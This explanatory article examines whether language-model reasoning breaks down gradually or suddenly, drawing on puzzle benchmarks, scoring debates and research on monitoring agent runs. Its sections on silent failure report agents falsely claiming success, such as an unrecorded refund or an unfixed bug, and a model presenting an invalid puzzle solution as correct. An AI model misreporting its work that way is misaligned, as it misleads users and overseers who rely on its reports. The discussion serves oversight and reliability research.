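# Does AI Reasoning Break Down Gradually or Suddenly, and Can Monitors Catch It?

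## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to break down?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Its reasoning breaks down when it fails at a long or hard task even though it can do shorter or easier versions. For example, it may add two numbers correctly but get the total of a long column wrong, or fix small software bugs but fail to fix a bigger one. The subject drew wide attention in 2025, after experiments in which models solved small puzzles but failed on larger versions, and researchers have since argued about what such failures mean.

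People disagree about whether reasoning breaks down gradually or suddenly partly because they use "collapse", "cliff" and "breaking point" to mean different things. The words can refer to poor results on hard tasks, a point partway through one attempt where the reasoning goes wrong, or a failure that nobody expected. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

### Models, agents and runs

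A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This text is called "written reasoning" or, technically, "chain of thought". OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, explains that breaking a complex task into smaller steps can make the answer more accurate and can indicate how the model reached it.

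An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. An ordinary program, called the harness, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Suppose a company's billing software prints the wrong tax on some invoices, and someone gives the bug report to an agent. The agent searches the code, reads some files, settles on an explanation, edits a function, runs the tests and submits its fix. Say this takes 50 steps. Each step consists of a thought (written reasoning), an action (a command such as "open this file") and an observation (whatever the computer returns). The whole attempt is called a run. A second run on the same bug may go differently, because a model's output is partly random.

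Fifty steps is a realistic length. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent averaged 61 steps per run on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects.

Whether a run succeeded depends on the state of the world at the end, whatever the agent claims in its last message. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. For the billing bug, the outcome is whether the invoices are now correct.

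### Three questions inside one word

The word "collapse" runs together three questions:

- How does the share of successful runs change as tasks get harder?
- How does the chance of an error change as a single run proceeds?
- Does anyone watching see the failure when it happens?

The billing company could measure the effect of difficulty by sorting its bugs from trivial to very hard, letting the agent try each one several times, and plotting task accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the whole task comes out right. A steep fall over a narrow range of difficulty is an accuracy cliff. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a breaking point in roughly this way, as "a transition region on a performance–horizon curve", where the horizon is the length of the task. Its definition also includes a shift in that region from recoverable errors to irreversible derailment. This shift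 happens within a run, so a curve across tasks cannot show it on its own.

The basic measure within a run is step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured it on a task where a model keeps a running sum. The paper counts a step as correct if the model updates the sum properly, even if the sum was already wrong when the step began. For task accuracy, it counts a run as failed if the model makes a mistake at any step. Both measures are harder to apply when an agent is fixing a real bug, because it can make a mistake, notice it and still deliver a good fix, and it is often unclear which step was the mistake. Shen and colleagues asked several language models to name the first wrong step in each of 57 runs. Among pairs of models from different generations, the pair that agreed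 most often gave exactly the same answer for only 21 runs.

Task accuracy can fall a long way as tasks get longer, even if step accuracy stays constant. If the billing agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, it completes a 10-step fix about 90% of the time, a 50-step fix about 61% of the time and a 300-step fix about 5% of the time. The agent is as reliable at step 299 as at step 2. Each failed run in this example fails at a single step, so a smooth decline in accuracy across task lengths can consist entirely of sudden failures.

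Researchers often summarise an agent by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. But it is risky to use the underlying curve to infer how the chance of failure changes during a run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data from a collection of different tasks cannot separate how risk develops within a task from how tasks differ from each other.

Shen and colleagues studied how individual runs fail by rebuilding the state of the computer after a given step of a failed run and letting the agent continue from there. They did this at least eight times per point, and 32 times where they wanted more precision. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's remaining chance of success at that step. Over a failed run, this chance falls from the agent's usual success rate for the task to zero. They call the failure a "cliff" if the largest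 single drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. (This kind of cliff happens within one run, whereas an accuracy cliff is a feature of a curve across many tasks, and neither implies the other.) Of 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. All 47 came from bugs that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so the proportions may differ for bugs far beyond its ability.

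Whether reasoning breaks down gradually or suddenly does not determine whether anyone notices. At step 7, the billing agent from the earlier example wrongly suspects the rounding function, and it spends the next twenty steps collecting support for the idea. Its chance of a correct fix falls from 75% to almost nothing. No command fails in that time, and at step 50 the agent submits a new rounding function and reports the bug fixed. Shen and colleagues recorded nearly the same decline on a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. From step 5, six of eight continuations succeeded. The chance of success then dwindled over some twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea about one function, and no error message or failing test followed its edit to reveal the mistake.

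Now suppose that at step 20 the billing agent deletes a configuration file by mistake, and every test crashes from then on. This breakdown is very sudden and very easy to notice. Shen and colleagues found a milder case in a run on a bug in the web framework Django. The largest drop in the run, from 7 successes in 32 continuations to 1 in 32, came in the same step as a crash report from a script the agent had written.

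Sudden failures can also be hard to notice. In a 57-step run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 after step 5 to 0 in 32 after step 6. At step 6, the agent had turned to the wrong part of the code, but it only searched for a file. It first edited the code at step 23, and the first explicit sign of failure appeared at step 31, so someone following along would have dated the breakdown about 25 steps too late.

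Engineers in safety-critical industries treat how abruptly a system fails and whether it can foresee failure as separate properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power to score AI agents separately on robustness and predictability. Robustness includes whether an agent degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions worsen, while predictability includes whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.

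### Failures that show and failures that do not

A silent failure is a failed run whose output gives no sign that it failed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe the typical case, in which the agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and answers fluently. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies one kind, "false success", in which the agent claims to have done something it hasn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Of 1,730 failed runs in simulated customer service, 36% ended with such a claim. Another 44% ended with the agent admitting that it could not do the task, handing over to a human or asking whether to proceed, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the runs by matching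 phrases in the closing message, and human labels agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on who is checking. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant system in daily use that had 4,286 automatic software tests and 827 further checks. People looking at the output eventually caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the automatic checks kept passing during most incidents. These figures come from one system and exclude failures that nobody ever caught.

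Failure disclosure is a model's statement that its attempt did not succeed. The billing agent might end its run with "the tax is still wrong on credit notes and I could not find the cause". Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that disclosing failure is different from being right. Two models can fail equally often, but one might say so while the other stops without comment or presents the wrong answer as correct. A test that records only correct answers gives both the same score, though a supervisor would much prefer the model that discloses its failures.

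A monitor is a program or a second model that watches a run and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting a failure at completion from predicting it beforehand. A monitor that flags the fix after reading all 50 steps of the billing run has detected a failure. To predict the failure, it would have to raise the alarm while the outcome was still open, for example at step 15.

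Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

AUROC is easy to misread. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two Django bugs that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one bug nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor gives every attempt at the easy bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard bug a risk of 0.9, without using any information from the run. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard bug and the success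 is on the easy one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In another 18, both runs are on the same bug and tie, and each tie counts as half a point, which adds 9 points. The monitor ranks the last pair incorrectly. It scores 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish successful from failed runs on the same bug.

The remedy is to compare failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. The same monitor scores exactly 0.5 on this within-task AUROC. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a run in progress needs the within-task figure, though the ordinary AUROC can still help someone decide which bugs to give the agent.

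### Why the shape matters for oversight

A warning is possible only if something observable changes before the damage is done. When the damage happens depends on the job. If the billing agent works on a copy of the code, a bad fix harms nobody until the company installs it, so a check after step 50 is early enough. If the agent works on the live customer database and deletes records at step 20, a check after step 50 can only detect the loss. Bengio and colleagues note that agent failures can cause greater harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene.

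A gradual decline in an agent's chance of success leaves a supervisor time to react, but only if the supervisor can detect it. Nobody can observe that chance directly, and Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per run to trace it. A live monitor has access only to the text, the commands and the computer's replies, which may look the same throughout the decline. In the 47 failed runs, 81% of the steps with the largest drop were ordinary reading of files, compared with 75% of all steps, so the type of action barely helped identify them.

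The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, which would be around step 14 in the billing example. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, so a supervisor who reviewed only code changes would usually have started too late to prevent it.

A sudden failure need not be a disaster, because a monitor can still catch it afterward. No monitor could have detected the Matplotlib failure in advance, since the agent's chance of success fell to zero in one step. But 51 steps remained, and an alarm during any of them could have prevented further wasted work and kept a bad fix out of the software. Without an alarm, the agent's final message is the last thing the company reads before it installs the fix, and the failure stays hidden unless the model discloses it or someone checks the invoices.

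## What happens to accuracy when puzzles are made harder?

Puzzles are convenient for measuring how accuracy changes with difficulty because a puzzle can grow by one piece while its rules stay the same, and a short program can check every move. With software bugs, one can be harder than another for many reasons at once. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested leading reasoning models on four puzzles and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Much of the later debate about sudden drops in accuracy goes back to their results.

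### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned to puzzles partly because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Humans did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, so the newer problems were probably no harder. Models did worse on them, perhaps because the older problems had found their way into the training data. The four puzzles were:

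- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks has to move from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** In a single row, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
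- **River Crossing.** A number of actors, each with an agent, cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** Stacks of lettered blocks have to end up in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move.

The main comparison was between models that write out their reasoning and models that don't. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and the other was DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning, and V3, which does not. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move failed the attempt, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

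On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues also compared the models at equal token budgets, where a model that gives short answers can make many attempts and gets credit if any succeeds. Neither kind solved the large puzzles in that comparison either.

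The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives these details for Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning is nearly always right |
| 7 | 127 | Models still solve more than half of puzzles of about this length, but a collapse begins |
| 8 | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 solves 18.2% |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 collapses |
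| 10 | 1,023 | The first wrong move typically comes at around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | The first wrong move can come before move 50 |

Accuracy drops suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. But every extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so going from 7 disks to 9 makes it four times as long. The drop would look more gradual if plotted against the number of moves.

### Did the models run out of room?

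Critics suspected that the models failed on puzzles with long solutions because they ran out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen (2025) credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, estimates that each move in Tower of Hanoi takes ten tokens. At that rate, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, so no model could have passed at 13 disks or more with a limit of 64,000.

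*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) assumed eight tokens per move and reached the same limit of 13 disks. It argued that the models had fallen off a "resource cliff" and that 13 disks matched the reported failures. But R1 collapsed at 9 disks, where the move list takes only about 5,000 tokens. The paper adds that written reasoning can use another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, which still leaves more than half of the budget.

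Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. An earlier draft put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the results, but it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, as commenters pointed out.

Lawsen also argues that models cut their answers short to save space. In one user's replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This surely accounts for some failures. But an answer that only stops early contains no wrong moves, and in the Apple experiments the simulator typically found one about a tenth of the way through a 10-disk solution. The objection about space is right for puzzles with more than 12 disks, which Shojaee and colleagues dropped from the revised version of their paper, but it does not explain the collapse at 8 or 9 disks.

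Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling causes the collapse. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When they set R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, the model collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause.

This test is weaker evidence of a sudden breakdown than it seems. Tower of Hanoi has one standard starting position for each number of disks, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Its accuracy at each size will therefore be close to either 0% or 100%, which makes a sudden drop almost inevitable. The test also doesn't rule out that small, steady errors could add up to the same curve.

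Khan and colleagues also object that the Apple results lack confidence intervals. This is a fair criticism of the comparisons on medium-sized puzzles, because a score of 18.2% on at most 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 40%. It matters less for the collapse, since 25 failures in 25 attempts make a true success rate above about 14% implausible.

### Puzzles that nobody could solve

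River Crossing mistakenly included puzzles that have no solution. The boat held three people in puzzles with four or more pairs, and Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross safely in a boat that size. The models had scored zero on these unsolvable puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues removed from the revised version.

They kept their conclusion because most models already failed at three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could go wrong as early as move 4. The objection therefore rules out the large puzzles as evidence, but not the failures on small ones.

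Lawsen also suggests that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the large puzzles were impossible. Results from Khan and colleagues make this doubtful. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini several River Crossing puzzles without tools, including a solvable one with five pairs and a three-person boat. The model failed on all but trivial cases and repeatedly declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". So a model that calls a puzzle impossible may only have failed to find the solution.

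The opposite error also occurs. In one run of a two-pair puzzle that takes five moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected three lines of play for rule violations that had not happened. It then failed silently by missing a real violation, in which one actor was left with the other's agent, and presenting the result as a correct solution.

Lawsen also notes a subtler problem with Blocks World. The prompt asks for the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepts any valid sequence. Finding a solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the puzzle grows. A model that follows the prompt is therefore attempting a much harder task than the one it is graded on. It is unclear how much this lowered the scores.

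The puzzles are also hard to compare with one another. Models solved more than half of Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need around 100 moves, yet they failed River Crossing puzzles that need 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models saw fewer examples of River Crossing in training because the web has fewer of them. Lawsen argues that a simple rule determines the next move in Tower of Hanoi, whereas other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move puzzle requires only a small search. Neither side tested its explanation. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* calls it a classic blunder to overlook mundane explanations for a model's results in favour of the more exciting hypothesis under test.

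### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. Their reasoning then became shorter, even though most runs were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental limit on how well these models can use extra thinking.

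Where correct solutions appeared in Claude's written reasoning varied with the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, the model often found the answer early and then kept going. In one run with two disks, it found the three-move solution and repeatedly went over it before answering. On medium puzzles, it tended to try wrong solutions first and find the right one late. With 8 or more disks, it hardly ever found a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

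The critics don't dispute that the reasoning got shorter, only why. The commenters who corrected Lawsen's draft noticed that on large puzzles, models skip the move-by-move working and go straight to the final list. That would shorten the reasoning even if models had no general limit on thinking. It could also cause the collapse in accuracy, if models make more mistakes when they skip the working. The experiments can't show whether the shorter reasoning caused the failures or resulted from them.

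Either way, unusually short reasoning on a large task might be a useful warning sign for a supervisor, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test this.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method in the prompt. For Tower of Hanoi, the method is recursive: to move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. Although the model only had to follow these instructions, its accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks as without them.

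One objection is that the models already knew the method, so the prompt told them nothing new. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, which shows that they knew how to solve the puzzle, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues replied with a second test on Checker Jumping, a less famous puzzle, and again found no benefit from supplying the method. But this method is a search procedure that tries possible moves one after another and backs up at each dead end. Following it by hand takes far more work than writing down a list of prescribed moves, so it is not surprising that it didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger, and it shows that a model can be given a method and still fail to carry it out over many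 moves.

Khan and colleagues agree that the models fail at execution, but they blame the experiment, which did not let the models write and run code. When they gave Python to o4-mini and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without written reasoning, both solved River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs. The models typically wrote a program that searched through all reachable positions.

With 20 pairs and a boat for four, the puzzle has too many positions to search. GPT-4o chose a plausible but wrong plan, followed it without detecting the error, and gave a complete but invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found that it failed, switched to a different method and solved the puzzle. These are single cases, so they show that both outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur.

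Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate by hand knows that software could do it, but wants to find out what the students understand. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can work out in text alone, and in that sense the collapse is real.

However, the ban limits what the results imply about agents, which can usually run code. The Apple experiments don't show that an agent must fail whenever a task has a few hundred steps, and other researchers have since completed million-step tasks by dividing them among many small agents. But GPT-4o's invalid solution shows that tools don't eliminate the problem. Unlike GPT-4o, o4-mini used Python to check its plan as well as to carry it out.

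### Newer models and more puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with nine types of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They gave each type five or six levels of difficulty and wrote a program to check the answers exactly. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, and the newer GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

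The later models did better on some of Apple's puzzles. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro held up while the others often collapsed from the second level onward. GPT-5 Pro also lasted longest on Checker Jumping. It was the strongest model overall, succeeding about 80% of the time across all puzzles and levels, but it failed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, where only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. These models have since been superseded, so the levels at which they failed are a poor guide to what the best models can do today.

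Utsho and colleagues found that the average success rate dropped most steeply between the third and fourth difficulty levels, and they call the overall pattern a "reasoning collapse". The change was abrupt on some puzzles. In Water Jug, where the solver has to measure an exact amount of water with two jugs, all six models passed the third level, one passed the fourth and none passed the fifth.

Two features of the study make sharp drops easy to find. It defines the collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point, even a very smooth one. The difficulty levels also have no common unit, so the step from level 3 to level 4 may be a larger increase in difficulty than the step before it.

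The second is that Utsho and colleagues classify a run as a "collapse" when the model gives no complete, readable answer within its output limit, and they did not raise that limit for harder puzzles. Almost half of the runs by Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, ended this way. Some of these runs may have needed a higher limit, so the earlier objection about output limits applies here too. A higher limit would not always have helped, though. On harder puzzles, the researchers often saw longer reasoning that still ended in a wrong answer, as well as reasoning that became repetitive or broke off.

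CodeWalk, a test from October 2026, makes tasks harder by composing them from more parts. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell suddenly, from 53.8% to 3.8% after one composition, mostly because its runs timed out. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell more gradually, from 68.8% to 35.0% over ten compositions.

### Seven models that fail at the same point

In the later literature, accuracy drops most sharply on school arithmetic. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated algebra problems in which they could vary one source of difficulty at a time. In one series, models had to add several products of single digits, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven models scored 100% with up to 12 products and 0% with 30, even though they differed greatly in size. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), while Qwen3 235B has 235 billion.

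Patil and colleagues conclude that the models share an architectural limit. They argue that the models have no dedicated place to store many intermediate results at once, and that adding parameters doesn't provide one. If they are right, the finding is important because some sudden drops in accuracy would occur at the same puzzle difficulty even in larger models.

There are reasons for caution. The researchers told the models to solve the problems step by step, so the models could write down each product instead of holding it internally. The seven models, which came from different developers, may also have failed together because of something the tests had in common, such as a cap on answer length. And between 12 and 30 products, the researchers tested only 20 and 25, so models that seem to fail at the same point could differ by several products.

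Patil and colleagues say they used 50 problems at each level, but some of their scores are 17% and 67%. With 50 problems, a model can score 16% or 18%, but not 17%. Scores of 17% and 67% would fit 6 or 12 problems. If they used that few, many of the drops in accuracy could be less steep than they look.

Accuracy followed different patterns in their other series. On chains of calculations in which each step uses the previous result, GPT-4o Mini fell from 100% at four steps to 0% at five. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 declined more gradually and still solved some nine-step chains. When asked to add the same number repeatedly, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to 300 terms because it multiplied instead of adding. None of the seven models is a reasoning model of the kind Apple studied, so these limits may not apply to such models.

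### A gradual decline on the chessboard

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, report a much smoother decline in accuracy. They tested seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on the N-queens problem, which involves placing *N* queens on an *N* × *N* chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% on a 4 × 4 board to 90.4% on an 8 × 8 board and 79.4% on a 12 × 12 board. The largest model fell from 100% to 91%, and the smallest from 96% to 72%.

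Accuracy figures like these depend heavily on the prompt. The one used here states the rules, sets out a checking procedure and includes worked examples for the two smallest boards. Average accuracy across all board sizes was 90.0% with this prompt and 37.4% with a plain one. Removing only the checking procedure lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 83.8% to 58.9%.

Xu and colleagues argue that the gentle decline in accuracy suggests genuine reasoning about the rules. But their version of the task is far easier than the full problem, because all but one of the queens are already on the board and the model only has to place the last one. The other queens occupy different columns, so the last queen must go in the only free column. The model can ignore the diagonals and find that column by looking for the missing number in a list of at most 12. This takes so few steps that a slow decline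 on the task reveals very little about long chains of reasoning.

Some details of the results are also puzzling. Any wrong answer puts the last queen in an occupied column, yet the researchers classify only 13% of errors as column violations and 80% as diagonal violations. They also report 200 boards per model and prompt, spread evenly over nine sizes, which leaves about 22 boards per size. One model scores 99% on the smallest size, which is impossible with so few boards. The broad trend may well be right, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact shape of the curve.

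### Does the shape of the curve reveal real reasoning?

Several of these researchers treat the shape of the accuracy curve as a clue to how a model solves problems. Utsho and colleagues, who state the idea most explicitly, expect performance to decline gradually as problems get harder if models follow an algorithm, and to drop abruptly if they match patterns from their training data. Xu and colleagues likewise take a gradual decline as a sign of reasoning.

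Neither a sudden drop in accuracy nor a gradual decline shows whether a solver is reasoning. A pocket calculator follows exact rules for addition, but its accuracy falls from perfect to zero once the numbers no longer fit on its display. A solver that applies the right method with a small, constant error rate per step can also show a steep drop if the number of steps doubles at each level of difficulty. A student who has memorised the answers to most small puzzles, some medium ones and a few large ones will show a gradual decline without any reasoning.

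How suddenly accuracy drops does not by itself show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns, because changing the randomness of the model's output can turn a sharp drop into a gradual one. In the Apple experiments on Blocks World, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks when its temperature, which controls that randomness, was set to zero. At the normal temperature, the same model solved 44.1% of the 4-block puzzles and did not collapse completely until 30 blocks.

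Claude 3.5 Haiku's perfect score on repeated addition also fits poorly with the idea. The model avoided a sudden drop in accuracy by recognising the pattern that adding a number 300 times is the same as multiplying it by 300. Most people would call that good reasoning, so the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching may be too crude to describe what happened.

Where the errors occur is more revealing than how steeply accuracy falls. In Tower of Hanoi, the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are identical to the complete solution for 10 disks. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12. The early moves are no harder with 12 disks, so a solver that followed the recursive method equally well in both cases should get equally far on average. Chance could produce a few such pairs of runs. If the difference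 appears across many runs, it would mean that the stated size of the puzzle changes how the model approaches even the opening moves.

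## Can small, steady errors look like a sudden collapse?

Task accuracy can fall a long way even if a model is equally reliable at every step, as with the billing agent. Steady errors explain part of the evidence for sudden collapse, but some drops are too steep for the simplest version of this explanation, in which every step has the same, independent chance of error.

### Multiplying the odds

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the model never repairs an error, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.99, task accuracy falls below 50% at 69 steps, to 37% at 100 and to 13% at 200. Raising *p* to 0.999 moves the 50% point to 693 steps, because a model that errs a tenth as often can handle a task about ten times as long with the same accuracy.

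Plotted against the number of steps, this curve falls fastest at the start and then flattens out, with no sudden drop. This is because each step removes 1% of the runs that are still correct.

The curve looks different if the horizontal axis shows puzzle size and each increase in size doubles the number of steps, as each extra disk does in Tower of Hanoi. A solver with a step accuracy of 99.5% would complete 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 73% with 6, 53% with 7, 28% with 8, 8% with 9 and under 1% with 10. Although its step accuracy is the same at every size, someone looking at that chart would probably say the solver breaks down at around 8 disks.

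One of the Apple results fits this account well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that rate it would solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles, and a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a better than 40% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row. So R1's fall to zero at 9 disks needs no sudden change in the model. (A constant error rate can't explain why some first mistakes came earlier with 12 disks than with 10.)

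### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring method, like the choice of axis, can make steady errors look like a sudden collapse. If each step has a *p* = 0.99 chance of being correct, a run of 100 steps contains one wrong step on average, a run of 200 contains two, and a run of 400 contains four. The number of wrong steps rises in a straight line, but if researchers count only perfect runs as successes, the success rate falls from 37% to 13% to 2%.

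This argument became well known through a dispute about model size rather than task length. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict them. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these apparent jumps came from how the models were scored. For example, three models with step accuracies of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% would score 0.1%, 50% and 93% on a 693-step task that allows no mistakes. The second model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it only makes fewer mistakes per step.

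Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For answers of four or five digits, the share that were exactly correct rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some right, an accuracy so low that a small test can miss it.

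They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This second score involves no multiplication, but it can still jump. On a question with two options, the probability of the correct one can rise gradually from 45% to 55%, and the score goes from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as the general mechanism, in which a hidden quantity changes smoothly and the test shows only whether it has passed a threshold.

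Later work suggests that scoring does not fully explain these sudden changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared only after a model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes abrupt switches in behaviour during training that remain when researchers compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all.

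Continuous scores are still useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the DataDecide project, which used such scores to make results on five standard tests more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the eventual computing power.

This evidence is about how models change as they grow or train for longer, so it can't settle what happens when a task gets longer. But researchers can apply the same check to longer tasks. If a sudden drop in performance disappears when they count wrong steps, it is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The drop may still matter a great deal to the user, because if one wrong step ruins the job, a 13% chance of a perfect run is only a 13% chance of success.

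### Drops that are too steep

If each step has the same, independent chance of error, doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy, so 90% becomes 81%, 50% becomes 25% and 20% becomes 4%. The largest possible drop from one doubling is 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%. If accuracy falls by clearly more than that, either the steps have become harder or the errors are not independent.

In the arithmetic results from Patil and colleagues, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 products to 0% at 30, much faster than a constant error rate allows. Even if the true accuracy at 12 products was only 90%, a constant error rate would leave 77% at 30.

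*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports both patterns on one task, in which a model must chain together statements that two things are equivalent. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 handles single links but errs in about 58% of cases with two links and 85% with three. If its error rate per link were constant, a 58% error rate at two links would imply 35% at one and 73% at three, so V3.2 does better than that on short chains and worse on longer ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 errs in less than 1% of cases, and its error rate rises slowly as the chain grows, which looks much more like gradual accumulation.

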